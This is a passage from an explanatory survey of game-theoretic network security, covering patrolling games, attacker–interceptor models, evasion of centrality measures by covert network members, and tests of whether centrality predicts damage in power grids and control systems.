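When the defender can scan three nodes (s = 3), the attackers in the five-node network move to a and e, with probability 1/2 each. These nodes are three links apart, so no connected group of three contains both. The defender scans c, d and e half the time and otherwise scans a, b and either c or d. When the defender could scan only two nodes, the attackers chose a, c and d and avoided e. A small change in the defender's equipment therefore changes which nodes are safe to attack, which a ranking based on the network alone cannot reflect.

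The lowest possible defence ratio is now n/s. Rings always reach it, but a tree does so only if it splits into separate connected pieces of s nodes each. In the worst networks, the ratio is about twice as high. One example is a hub with four arms of two nodes each, when a scan covers four nodes. A scan that includes the tip of one arm also includes the hub and the node between them, so its one remaining node cannot reach another tip. The attackers use the four tips, so the ratio is 4, compared with a minimum of 9/4 = 2.25.

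Finding the defender's best plan is NP-hard even on trees. The proof uses a hub with arms of different lengths, where the best plan requires sorting the arms into groups of exactly the right total length. Akrida and colleagues also give a fast method that covers the network with overlapping groups and picks one at random. Its defence ratio is at most about three times the best possible, and close to twice when the scan is small compared with the network.

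### Patrols

*Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) adds time to the problem. An attack takes t consecutive periods at one node. In each period, the patroller stays in place or moves to a neighbouring node, and the attack fails if the patroller visits the attacked node during the attack. The attacker chooses the node and the starting time without seeing the patroller. All nodes are again worth the same.

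If an attack takes only one period, central nodes have no extra protection. The patroller can be in only one place at a time, so the best plan covers each of the n nodes with probability 1/n. If attacks take two periods or more, the hub of a star becomes a bad target. A patroller who checks the leaves one after another is at the hub every second period, so every attack on the hub fails. The attacker therefore chooses a leaf at random. The patroller needs 2m periods to check all m leaves, and so stops an attack lasting t periods with probability t/(2m). With four leaves, this is 25 percent for a two-period attack and 50 percent for a four-period one.

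The 25 percent is the same as in the link game, and Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2017) explain why in *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks*. In two periods, a patroller can visit at most the two ends of a link. If attacks take two periods and the patroller repeats a route with an even number of periods, the patroller's best plan on any network is to choose a link as in the link game and walk back and forth along it.

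For attacks of three periods or more, Alpern and colleagues proved that attacking the neighbour of a leaf is never better than attacking the leaf itself. A patroller has no reason to stay on a leaf for three periods in a row, since spending the middle period at the neighbour would stop the same attacks and more. A patroller who visits the leaf during an attack therefore also visits the neighbour during it. In the five-node network, this means the attacker has no reason to attack b, which ranks highest on every centrality measure, rather than a, which ranks lowest.

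On a line of n nodes, the best nodes to attack depend on the number of periods t that an attack takes. If t is at least n − 1, the attacker should choose one of the two ends at random. The patroller walks from end to end and back, which takes 2(n − 1) periods, and stops the attack with probability t/(2(n − 1)), or with certainty if t is larger than 2(n − 1). On a line of five nodes, a four-period attack on an end succeeds half the time, while one on the middle node always fails because the patroller passes that node every four periods.

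The attacker may also need to time attacks differently at different nodes. On a line of six nodes with a five-period shift and three-period attacks, the attacker can play optimally by attacking an end node with probability 3/4, at any time. Otherwise, the attacker hits one of the two middle nodes, and only in the middle of the shift. The patroller stops 37.5 percent of attacks under this plan, compared with 43 percent if the attacker ignores timing.

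Walking back and forth is a poor patrol when attacks are short compared with the line, because it visits the end nodes half as often as the others. Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues (2016), in *Patrolling a border*, solve the game for lines of any length and attacks of any duration. The table shows the chance that the patroller stops a three-period attack on a line of ten nodes. In the second plan, the patroller walks back and forth along the whole line with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays on the two nodes at one end.

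| Node attacked | Always back and forth | Sometimes stay at one end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 (the ends) | 17% | 25% |
| 2 or 9 | 28% | 33% |
| 3 to 8 | 33% | 25% |

The second plan is optimal, because an attacker who chooses equally among nodes 1, 4, 7 and 10 succeeds at least 75 percent of the time against any patrol. These nodes are three steps apart, so the patroller can't reach two of them during one attack. Under the second plan, the nodes next to the ends are the riskiest to attack, and the middle of the line is no riskier than the ends. Patrols therefore protect the centre of a star much more reliably than the centre of a long line.

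In other versions of the game, the attacker can strike anywhere along a link. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) considers networks in which a patroller can walk every link twice without turning straight back. If attacks are short enough, the attacker does best by choosing a point uniformly at random, so centrality doesn't help. Trees don't allow such a tour, because the patroller has to turn back at every leaf. *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks* (Bui and Lidbetter, 2022) proves that an easily computed patrol is optimal on every tree.

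*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) considers an attacker who can see when the patroller is present, for example because the patroller wears a uniform. It solves the game on a star for two-period attacks. The attacker should wait at a random leaf and strike in the second period after the patroller leaves, when the patroller is least likely to be at the hub and able to return in time.

### Attackers who travel to their target

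In the games so far, the attacker appears at a node without travelling there. *Attack and Interception in Networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2021) models an attacker who starts at a fixed node and carries something harmful, such as a bomb, along a path to a target. Every node on the path can intercept it. If an attack on node i succeeds, the attacker gains b(i), a number between 0 and 1, and the node loses the same amount. Each node chooses its own probability x of intercepting whatever arrives, at a cost of x²/2. All players choose at the same time.

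A node that is certain to face an attack sets its interception probability equal to its value b, so the attack is worth b(1 − b). For the attacker to always choose this target, b(1 − b) must be at least the value of every target on other routes, and no target behind it can be worth more. This is the condition for both sides to choose the top node, with 1 − b as the chance that an attack gets past the guard. Since b(1 − b) is never more than 0.25, the attacker will not always choose this target if another route leads to one worth more than 0.25.

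A target's high value can also prevent the attacker from choosing it with certainty. If one target is worth 0.5 and another on a separate route is worth 0.2, the attacker always attacks the first, because that yields 0.25 even after the target protects itself, compared with 0.2 for the second. If the first is worth 0.8, it protects itself so heavily against a certain attack that attacking it yields only 0.16, so the attacker has to mix between the two.

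Bloch and colleagues proved that if no two nodes have the same value, the game has exactly one equilibrium, apart from irrelevant detours through nodes that are never targets. When the attacker mixes, every target in the support must offer the same expected gain, U. An attacker who reaches target k can either strike there or continue to a later target i, and is indifferent between the two only if b(i) · (1 − x(i)) = b(k). Three rules follow:

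- Targets become more valuable along each path of attack.
- The attacker reaches each later target through the least valuable of the targets that lead to it, since that one protects itself least.
- The probability of an attack on node i is x(i) · (1 − x(i))/U.

Their example is a hypothetical terrorist in Baghdad who chooses among seven cities. It uses airline routes from December 2020 and made-up values. The probabilities in the table solve their equations, but the paper prints slightly different attack probabilities, including 22 percent for Paris, that do not.

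| Target | Value | Route from Baghdad | Chance that the attacker chooses it | Chance that it stops an attack that arrives | Chance that an attack on it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amman | 0.60 | direct | 3.5% | 2.1% | 98% |
| Beirut | 0.61 | direct | 6.1% | 3.7% | 96% |
| Istanbul | 0.62 | direct | 8.5% | 5.3% | 95% |
| Dubai | 0.63 | direct | 10.8% | 6.8% | 93% |
| Paris | 0.70 | via Beirut | 19.1% | 12.9% | 84% |
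| London | 0.71 | via Amman | 22.3% | 15.5% | 83% |
| New York | 0.80 | via Istanbul | 29.7% | 22.5% | 73% |

The attacker most often chooses the city that is hardest to attack, whereas in Riehl and Cao's game the attacker favoured the least valuable nodes in the support. The results differ because each city here pays for its own protection. Without strong protection, New York would be a more attractive target than the other cities, but it buys that protection only if attacks on it are likely.

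About 71 percent of attacks pass through Amman, Beirut or Istanbul on the way to Paris, London or New York. Defenses in the first three cities do little to protect the targets beyond them, because each city spends only enough to reduce its own risk. A node that is never a target spends nothing on defense, however many routes run through it. In the patrolling game, a star's hub is the safest node because one defender protects the whole network. If each node protects only itself, a busy junction may not hinder attackers.

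Bloch and colleagues also consider a single agency that runs the whole defence and protects every node on a path of attack, including nodes that are not targets. When the network is a line, this leaves the attacker worse off and every target better off except possibly the first, which may need a subsidy to take part.

### When a new link hurts the attacker

A new link gives the attacker another route, and the attacker is free to ignore it. It can still make the attacker worse off. Suppose the attacker can reach a target k, worth 0.3, and behind it a target j, worth 0.8. Adding a direct link from the attacker to j has these effects:

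| | Without the direct link | With the direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker chooses j | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| Chance that j stops an attack that arrives | 62.5% | 64.7% |
| Chance that k stops an attack that arrives | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacker's expected gain | 0.284 | 0.283 |

Without the link, k sometimes stops attacks on their way to j. With the link, j loses this help and buys more protection. If the attacker still chose j 82.5 percent of the time, j would stop 66 percent of attacks, and an attack on it would be worth only 0.27. The attacker therefore shifts some attacks to k, which then also buys more protection. The attacker would not gain by ignoring the new link, because j would still have its extra protection.

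Bloch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. They proved that adding a direct link to a target always lowers the attacker's gain if the target is worth more than twice the node that used to come before it on the attacker's path, as long as the set of targets in the support stays the same. The loss in this example is only about half a percent, so the result is more useful as a warning that better-connected targets are not always easier to attack than as a reason to add links.

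The equations are easy to solve once the targets in the support are known, but Bloch and colleagues found a simple way to identify them only for lines. In *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023) extended this to all connected networks. Their algorithm first removes some nodes that are never targets but keeps the routes through them. The attacker can then reach every remaining node by a path along which values rise, as in the solution for lines. The running time grows at most as the fourth power of the number of nodes.

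## Hiding a central node from the ranking

The fifth premise is that the ranking comes from the true network. In the two-clique example, one link accidentally missing from the map put the wrong node first. Anyone who knows the formula behind a ranking can cause the same error on purpose. A defender can give the attacker a false map, or a node can change its real links until it no longer ranks near the top. A false map leaves the network itself unchanged, but if the real links change, the map is still accurate and the node may really matter less.

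### A false map

In the five-node network with Riehl and Cao's scores, one attack and no guards, an attacker with an accurate map hits b, and the defender loses 0.75. If the defender can relabel the map freely, an attacker who trusts it hits whichever node appears in b's place. The defender therefore puts a there and loses only 0.40.

An attacker who expects the map to be false does better to ignore it and pick a node at random, which gains the average score of 0.52. If the defender shuffles the labels at random, no attacker can gain more than that, so 0.52 is the value of the game. The false map reduces the defender's loss by 0.23. One hidden guard reduces it by more, 0.35, even when the attacker knows the network perfectly.

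Few defenders can fake the whole map every time. If the map is true with probability t and otherwise shows a in b's place, an attacker who follows it gains 0.75t + 0.40(1 − t) on average. This is more than a random guess gains when t is above 0.34, so following the map can be better than guessing even if the map is false more than half the time.

### Changing the real links

Waniek, Michalak and colleagues began research on nodes that evade centrality measures with *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016; journal version 2018). Concerned with privacy, they asked whether people can manage their own connections so that network analysis does not single them out. One member of the network, the evader, adds or removes links to lower its centrality while keeping its influence over the others.

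Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021) point out three limits of that study in *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*. The earlier study measured success by the evader's score, but an evader can lower its score and still rank first. It let the evader change links anywhere in the network, including links between strangers. It also assumed that the seeker, the party who ranks the nodes, does not suspect evasion.

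*Hiding from Centrality Measures* (2023), the extended version of their paper, shows how far the evader's rank can move when a single link changes. Where the table gives no limit, the rank can move by any number of places.

| Change | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader gains a link | can only rise | either way | either way |
| Evader loses a link | can only fall | either way | either way |
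| Two neighbours of the evader gain a link to each other | can fall, by at most 2 places | can only fall | either way |
| Two neighbours of the evader lose their link | can rise, by at most 2 places | can only rise | either way |
| Two other nodes gain a link | can fall, by at most 2 places | either way | either way |

A new link can lower the evader's degree ranking by at most two places, because it raises the degree of only two nodes. A link between two of the evader's neighbours cannot raise the evader's closeness ranking. Both neighbours are already one step from the evader, so the link shortens none of the evader's distances, but it may shorten theirs.

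Betweenness can move either way in every row, so an evader cannot predict a change's effect from theory alone. In simulations, one direction was usually much more likely than the other, and changes to the evader's own links moved its rank the most. But in the network behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings, cutting one of a node's own links failed to lower its closeness rank about a quarter of the time and its eigenvector centrality rank about a third of the time.

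In the five-node network, cutting the link between b and c leaves the line a–b–d–e–c. Node b falls behind d on closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and ties with d and e on degree. The new ranking is accurate because d is now more important than b. Removing b from the line cuts off only a, while removing d splits the other four nodes into two pairs. Evasion succeeds only if the evader's score falls by more than its actual role does, which is why the later models also track the evader's influence.

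### The seeker–evader game

In the game of Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues, the seeker first commits to probabilities for using degree, closeness, betweenness or eigenvector centrality. The evader sees these probabilities and then chooses which links to change, either by cutting its own links or by adding links between its neighbours.

The evader's payoff is a weighted average of two parts, one for rank and one for influence. The rank part is zero in first place, rises fastest around fifth place and then levels off. The influence part depends on how many others the evader can still expect to reach when it spreads an idea. The penalty for losing influence is the square of the loss, so a 10 percent loss gives a penalty of 0.01 and a 50 percent loss gives 0.25. The seeker knows how common each weighting is among evaders but not which one this evader has.

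The game is zero-sum, so the seeker does no worse by committing first, as long as it commits to probabilities over its strategies. Waniek and colleagues solve the game with integer programming, although linear programming is enough.

A network of ten nodes illustrates what the seeker can gain by being unpredictable. The evader x has three contacts, l, p and q. Node l has no other links. Node p leads to a node h, which has two more contacts of its own, and q leads to a chain of three more nodes. Nodes x and h tie for the highest degree, with three links each, and x has the highest betweenness. Suppose x can make one change and refuses to lose touch with more than one person. Only two changes are any use:

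| | Seeker ranks by degree | Seeker ranks by betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| x drops l | x falls to second | x stays first |
| x introduces p to q | x stays first, in a tie | x falls to fifth |

If the seeker always uses the same measure, x can always avoid ranking first. If the seeker chooses between the two measures by tossing a coin, x ranks first with probability one half, whichever change it makes. The seeker benefits from being unpredictable, as a guard does.

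In practice the seeker seems to need less randomness than this example suggests. Waniek and colleagues solved the game on four terrorist networks and one student's Facebook contacts, with 16 to 70 nodes each. In all but one network, the seeker's best plan was to use a single measure almost all the time, though the measure differed between networks.

They also solved it on artificial networks of 100,000 nodes. On average over 100 networks of each type, the seeker chose the most used measure with a probability of 96 percent in scale-free networks, 95 percent in random trees, 82 percent in preferential attachment networks, 63 percent in random networks and 48 percent in small-world ones. Because these are averages, a figure like 63 percent may mean that one measure was right for most of the networks and another for the rest. Choosing the right measure for the network probably matters more than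 mixing measures.

On the large networks, the evader's plans lowered its rank about equally well, so the choice between them depended mainly on how much influence each preserved.

### Hard in theory, easy in practice

Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an evader can get a given number of nodes ranked above it by making a limited number of changes in its own neighbourhood. This holds for degree, closeness and betweenness centrality.

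| Measure | Lowering the score as far as possible | Falling in the ranking through local changes | Finding the fewest local changes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | easy | NP-complete | a fast method stays within twice the minimum |
| Closeness | NP-complete | NP-complete | no fast method can guarantee better than a logarithmic factor |
| Betweenness | NP-complete | NP-complete | no fast method can guarantee better than a logarithmic factor |

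The logarithm is the natural logarithm of the number of changes the evader can choose from, so it is about 7 for 1,000 changes. The limits in the last column hold unless P = NP.

The result for degree is surprising, because lowering a node's own degree is trivial. The difficulty comes from raising other nodes above it. The proof starts from a standard hard problem, deciding whether a network G with n nodes contains a clique of k nodes. It builds a second network in which the evader has n + k − 2 links and each of G's nodes has n. The evader can add only links that exist in G, and at most k(k − 1)/2 of them. For k nodes to overtake the evader, each must gain at least k − 1 links. The budget is enough only if every new link joins two of those k nodes, which means they form a clique in G. With k = 3, for example, three nodes need two more links each, and three links are enough only if they form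 a triangle.

*Covert Networks* (Dey and Medya, 2019) explains the factor of two in a related problem, where a group hides its leaders by adding links among the other members. Suppose the nodes that must catch up with the leaders are a total of 12 links short. Each new link reduces this shortfall by at most two, so any plan needs at least six links. A plan in which every link helps only one node needs 12, which is at most twice the minimum.

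These results describe the worst case, and a network built to encode a clique problem is unlike most real ones. Dey and Medya used artificial networks of 70,000 nodes to test a method that is guaranteed only to stay within twice the minimum. It came close to the theoretical minimum almost every time. They warn that if hiding turns out to be easy on most networks, complexity protects a seeker much less.

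Small budgets make the problem easy too. In the network of the September 11 hijackers and their associates, the evader had 10,902 possible plans of up to four changes, few enough for a computer to try them all. An evader also needs only a plan that works, not the best one. *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* (Waniek and Rahwan, 2023) studies groups that want to lower their joint score. Finding the best plan is easy for degree but NP-complete for closeness and betweenness. In the experiments, however, the best plan against degree also worked well against the other measures, and it requires only what the group's members know about their own surroundings.

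A measure also isn't necessarily weak just because the evader's best plan against it is easy to compute. *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, 2020) considers people who keep in touch through several layers, such as email and phone. The evader must keep a direct link to every contact but can choose the layer for each one. If the seeker counts a person's contacts across all layers, finding the evader's best plan is easy because every plan gives the evader the same degree, so none helps them hide.

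### Which measures resist best

Wąs, Waniek and colleagues (2020), in *The Manipulability of Centrality Measures*, looked for a fair way to compare measures. They wrote down seven conditions that a score for manipulability should meet. For example, it should be 0 if no allowed change can lower the evader's rank and 1 if every change does. They proved that only one score meets all seven:

manipulability = average, over the networks considered, of 1 / (fewest changes that lower the evader's rank)

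In the five-node network, b scores 1 on closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality because cutting one link is enough to lower its rank. It scores 1/2 on degree centrality because it has one more link than the next-highest nodes, so a single change only creates a tie.

Experiments on six types of artificial network showed the same pattern. Degree was the hardest measure to manipulate in most settings, since the evader has to close the whole gap in links between itself and the next-ranked node. With the other measures, one well-chosen link is often enough. Eigenvector centrality was sometimes harder to manipulate than degree when the evader could only add links between its neighbours. The evader then has to raise a neighbour's score above its own, but its own score rises with the neighbour's.

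Most of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so one change was usually enough to lower the evader's rank. Scores were lower on preferential attachment networks and fell as the networks grew, because a large hub is far ahead of the other nodes. But the networks had at most 50 nodes, and a fall of one place counted as success. A seeker who investigates the top ten nodes would still investigate an evader who drops from first to second.

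Dey and Medya argue that leaders are harder to hide from core centrality than from degree. A k-core is a set of nodes that each have at least k links to others in the set, and a node's core centrality is the largest k for which it belongs to a k-core. Hiding leaders from core centrality is NP-complete even if their core centrality is only 3, whereas hiding them from degree takes polynomial time if their degrees are below a fixed limit. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan for hiding leaders from core centrality that is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

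This is again a worst-case result, and core centrality is also coarse. In the five-node network, b, c, d and e all score 2, so b has no higher rank to hide. In the two-clique network, the go-between x scores 2 and every other node scores 4. Dey and Medya also show that a type of network designed from scratch to conceal its leaders hides them from core centrality as well.

In simulations of layered networks with 2,000 nodes and three layers, centrality measures computed over all the layers together were on average much harder to evade than measures computed one layer at a time. A tactic that hid the evader from closeness computed over all layers could expose it on a single layer. In preferential attachment networks, no tactic moved the evader ten or more places in the ranking on any measure.

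Degree and whole-network measures have therefore been the most difficult to manipulate, and hubs in networks with very unequal degrees are the hardest nodes to hide. But degree is also one of the poorer guides to which nodes hold a network together. A bridge such as x, which stands out only on betweenness and closeness, can lose its top rank when a single link is added between its two neighbours. Removing x then no longer splits the network, so its lower rank is correct. The seeker is worse off when x matters for a reason the links don't record, such as giving the orders, because x is still important after its rank falls.

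### Designing a network to hide in

Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2020), in *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks*, give the hider more power by letting them design the whole network of n nodes as the leader of an organisation. The seeker sees the network, and then the hider picks a node to occupy while the seeker simultaneously picks one to inspect. The seeker catches the hider at the inspected node or any of its neighbours, and the network loses the inspected node either way. A captured hider pays a penalty β. A hider who escapes gets f(x), where x is the number of nodes in the hider's connected component.

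A star network is very bad for the hider because inspecting the hub reveals every node. The star was the best design for a defender who could guard the hub, but in this game no node has a guard.

Bloch and colleagues proved that the hider can always do best with a ring or a core–periphery network, possibly with some isolated nodes. In the core–periphery network, half of the nodes form a core that stays connected if any one of them is lost, and each core node has one leaf attached to it. The design differs slightly if the number of nodes is odd. The hider occupies a random leaf, and the seeker inspects a random core node. On the ring, both choose a node uniformly at random.

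An inspection on the ring covers three nodes, so the chance of capture is 3/n, and an escaped hider is left with n − 1 nodes. In the core–periphery network, an inspection covers only one leaf out of n/2, so the chance of capture is 2/n. But losing a core node also cuts off its leaf, which leaves n − 2. The hider's expected payoffs are:

- ring: (1 − 3/n) · f(n − 1) − 3β/n
- core–periphery: (1 − 2/n) · f(n − 2) − 2β/n

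Subtracting one from the other shows that the ring is at least as good when

(n − 3) · f(n − 1) − (n − 2) · f(n − 2) ≥ β

With ten nodes and f(x) = x², the left side is 567 − 512 = 55.

| Network of ten nodes | Chance of capture | Payoff if β = 0 | Payoff if β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 30% | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| Core–periphery | 20% | 51.2 | 31.2 |
| Ten isolated nodes | 10% | 0.9 | −9.1 |
| Star | 100% | 0 | −100 |

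If f grows in proportion to size, or more slowly, the connected part of the best network always has a core–periphery structure. If the penalty is high enough, the hider prefers to have no links.

A centrality ranking does not help find the hider in any of these designs. In a ring, all nodes tie on every measure. In the core–periphery network, the hider is at one of the least central nodes. The seeker still inspects the most central nodes, because inspecting one exposes a leaf and losing one damages the network more.

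Hiding reduces the network's value to the hider. A connected network of ten nodes would be worth 100 with no seeker, but the best design against a seeker is worth only 57, even when capture carries no penalty. Hiding also puts the hider farther from the other members, a loss the model does not count. The hub of a star is one step from every other node, while a node on a ten-node ring is 2.8 steps from the others on average. A leaf is 2.3 steps away on average even if all the core nodes are linked to each other. Bloch and colleagues expect that a hider who cared about distance would want a more densely linked core.

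When the ring beats the core–periphery network, other connected networks can be as good as the ring, including some made by adding links to it. To match the ring, a network must stay connected after losing any one node, at least a third of its nodes must have only two links, and the hider must always occupy one of these. These conditions are not always sufficient. A network with two hubs that are each linked to the same ten nodes meets them, but inspecting either hub exposes all ten. One design that works starts with a ring of twelve nodes. The hider reserves every third node as a hiding place and can link the other eight to each other as densely as it likes, which makes those eight prominent even though the leader is never at any of them.

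## How well centrality predicts damage in engineered networks

The first premise is that a node's centrality score measures the loss if that node fails. For power grids and control systems, we can test this against engineers' models of what happens when a part fails, rather than against another formula about links.

### Choosing one node to monitor

Nguyen and colleagues, who recommended centrality to defenders of control systems, measured how much protection defenders lose by using this shortcut. In their model, each node's value keeps moving towards those of its neighbours. An attacker adds a false signal at one or two nodes, and the damage is the total disturbance across the network. The defender monitors one node and detects the attack if the disturbance there passes a threshold. The attacker then chooses the nodes and the signal that do the most damage without being detected.

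Finding the best node to monitor requires considering every set of nodes the attacker might choose, which is 190 sets for two attacks on 20 nodes. Three shortcuts are to monitor the node with the highest degree, closeness or betweenness. A fourth takes the top node on each measure, computes the worst attack possible when each is monitored, and picks the node for which that attack does the least damage.

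The test used 30 random graphs for each even number of nodes from 10 to 20, with a 50 percent chance of a link between any two nodes. On graphs of up to 14 nodes, monitoring the node with the highest betweenness allowed at most 10 percent more damage than the optimum in at least three out of four graphs. On graphs of 16 to 20 nodes, that limit rose to 15 percent. The fourth rule stayed within the same limits and did better on average, while degree and closeness did worse. Using a single measure cut computing time by about 90 percent, and the fourth rule cut it by about 70 percent.

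Nguyen and colleagues also tried the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid in which a bus is a point where power lines meet. All three measures chose bus 4, which has five lines. The optimum was bus 2, which has four, but the difference in damage was under 2 percent. But even bus 8, which connects to the grid by a single line, was only 10 percent worse than the optimum, so any sensible rule would score well on this grid.

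The random graphs are also an easy test because each node links to about half of the others, so no node stands out much. The time saved matters most on large networks, but the gap was still growing with size when the experiments stopped at 20 nodes. The experiments also used only one monitor, so they did not test whether the top two or three nodes work well together.

### A score derived from the dynamics

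Two of the same researchers have since looked for a score that follows from the model. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, in *Katz Centrality-based Security in Large-Scale Networks*, a short paper from 2025, connect the worst-case damage to a variant of Katz–Bonacich centrality:

K = P + P² + P³ + …

Here P is the table of link strengths, with each node's incoming links divided by the total pull on that node. The entry K(m, i) adds up all the walks from node i to node m. It is also the level at which m settles if the attacker adds a constant 1 to everything that i sends its neighbours.

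They proved that if the attacker falsifies what node i sends, the monitor m with the larger ratio of K(m, i) to its alarm threshold allows less damage. In their algorithm, the defender looks for the smallest entry, which contradicts the theorem and must be a mistake.

Suppose that every link in the five-node network has strength 1, every node also pulls itself back towards zero with strength 1, and all alarm thresholds are 1. The table shows the damage, measured as the sum of the squares of the nodes' levels, from a steady attack that is as strong as possible without setting off the alarm.

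| Node monitored | Attack on a | Attack on b | Attack on c or d | Attack on e | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.8 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| b | 1.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| c or d | 9.3 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| e | 20.8 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

A defender who doesn't know where the attack will come should monitor b, the node that every centrality measure ranks first. If the defender knows the attacker will falsify what b sends, the best node to monitor is a, which ranks last on every measure but responds most strongly because it receives data only from b. As in the control games of Pirani and colleagues, the damage depends on both the attacked node and the monitored node.

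Monitoring the node with the highest betweenness is a heuristic. It has worked on the networks where people tried it, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on the next one. When a score is derived from a theorem, a defender can check whether the theorem's conditions hold. In *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks*, Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2026) argue that degree, betweenness and closeness do not apply directly to security problems, because they describe the links and ignore how the system's state changes over time.

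Their own condition is very restrictive. When all nodes have equal weight, the link between damage and K is exact if even the worst attack on an unmonitored network causes a total disturbance no larger than the lowest alarm threshold. The disturbance at any monitor is part of that total, so under this condition no attack can set off an alarm, and it makes no difference which nodes the defender monitors.

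The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the condition fails and the theory gives only an upper and a lower estimate. On random networks of 100 to 200 nodes, with a tenth of the nodes attacked and a tenth monitored, the two estimates were equal in the typical case. In three-quarters of cases, the upper estimate was at most 29 percent higher than the lower.

Under the theory, if the attacker's signals have no energy limit, the defender also needs at least as many monitors as attacked nodes, and the monitors' responses must be independent of one another. Monitors on c and d, which tie for second place on betweenness, respond identically to attacks on a and b, so they count as one monitor against those attacks.

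A method built on these ideas roughly matched the optimal solution on random graphs of 20 and 30 nodes, though it usually needed one more monitor. On a model of the Nordic transmission grid, the 2025 version found the best single monitor but only approximate solutions for several monitors.

### Simulating attacks on central nodes

Pal, Bluestein and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks*, simulated attacks on industrial plant networks, which connect ordinary computers to the devices that control machinery. Each network had 500 nodes and was a random graph, a star or a tree. The attacker had 75 resource units and the defender had 35. The attacker first used one unit on each of the top 25 nodes (5 percent), then half a unit on each neighbour it attacked from a captured node. In the unweighted networks, a direct attack succeeded 90 percent of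 the time against an undefended node and 10 percent of the time against a node with one unit of defence.

Pal and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each configuration, with each side ranking nodes by degree, betweenness or eigenvector centrality, or choosing them at random. The shape of the network mattered more than the pairing of strategies. The median share of nodes captured was about the same for every pairing, while trees resisted about 50 percent better than other network shapes. Defending by centrality worked at least 20 percent better than defending at random.

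The similar results across pairings are only weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because all three measures can give the same ranking, as they do in a star network.

More importantly, the simulation assumes that attackers choose targets by centrality. Pal and colleagues also present an equilibrium theorem, from Kovenock and Roberson, in which the attacker strikes a single node chosen at random. Their simulated attacker instead works down a list of 25 nodes, which they justify with industry reports that attackers go after a few "crown jewels". The simulation therefore estimates the damage if attackers behave this way, but it can't show that this is their best strategy.

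The theorem may also cover fewer networks than Pal and colleagues suggest. It applies to series-parallel networks, which can be built by joining pieces end to end or side by side. A network doesn't qualify if it contains four nodes with every pair connected by links or longer paths that don't cross. Such groups of nodes are common in sparse networks with many loops. Pal and colleagues argue that most sparse networks qualify because they rarely contain four nodes that are all directly linked, but this doesn't account for the longer paths.

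### Power grids

Betweenness assumes that traffic takes the shortest path, but electricity divides over all available routes, with more going where the resistance is lower. If the links of the five-node network were identical power lines, a quarter of the power sent from a to c would flow through d and e, although neither is on the shortest path.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared the two views on a test grid of 300 buses and 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes, chosen at random or by degree, betweenness, or the amount of power they carried. A simplified electrical model then recalculated the flows and disconnected overloaded lines, repeating until the cascade stopped. They measured the damage by the size of the blackout.

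Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent of demand on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least. Different rankings looked most dangerous under different measures of damage. Betweenness attacks lengthened the paths between nodes the most, degree attacks cut off the most generators, and attacks on the nodes that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts.

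Hines and colleagues also found that the correlation between the share of generators cut off and the size of the blackout was 0.62 for degree attacks but 0.14 for betweenness attacks. Many failures that cut off less than 10 percent of generators caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues still concluded that guarding substations with high traffic, degree or betweenness was probably cost-effective, because all three kinds of targeted attack did much more damage than random failures.

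Newer work has found similar results for power lines. In *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) studied the IEEE 39-bus system, a simplified New England grid with 46 lines. They scored each line by how much its loss changed the centrality of all the buses, and compared this with how heavily its loss loaded the remaining lines. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.20 and 0.32 for three centrality measures. Ranking lines by the power they carried gave a correlation of 0.81.

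This comparison leaves out 11 lines whose loss splits the grid, so the low correlations apply only to failures that leave the grid in one piece. Scores based on links should do best on the omitted lines.

The same study is also evidence against the second premise, that damages add up. Of 547 pairs of lines, 115 did at least 5 percent more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and the worst pair did more than seven times that sum.

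Centrality may be better at predicting which lines will be involved in a cascade than how severe the cascade will be. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, examined simulated cascades on three test grids and a model of the British grid. In 59 to 71 percent of comparisons, a line that took part in a cascade had higher betweenness than one that did not, while guessing would give 50 percent. But the betweenness of the first line to fail correlated only weakly with the severity of the cascade, with coefficients from −0.10 to 0.29.

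### The Internet's busiest-looking routers

In the Internet map that fell apart quickly when its hubs were removed, each node was a whole network, such as an Internet provider. The results differ for maps of routers, the machines that forward traffic.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that two networks can have the same list of degrees but opposite weaknesses, because hubs hold one network together and are at the edge of the other, which they considered closer to the real Internet. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* explains that high-degree routers collect the traffic of many users who each need little bandwidth, while the core is a mesh of routers with few links each. Measurements in *DIMES* also place the highest-degree routers outside the core.

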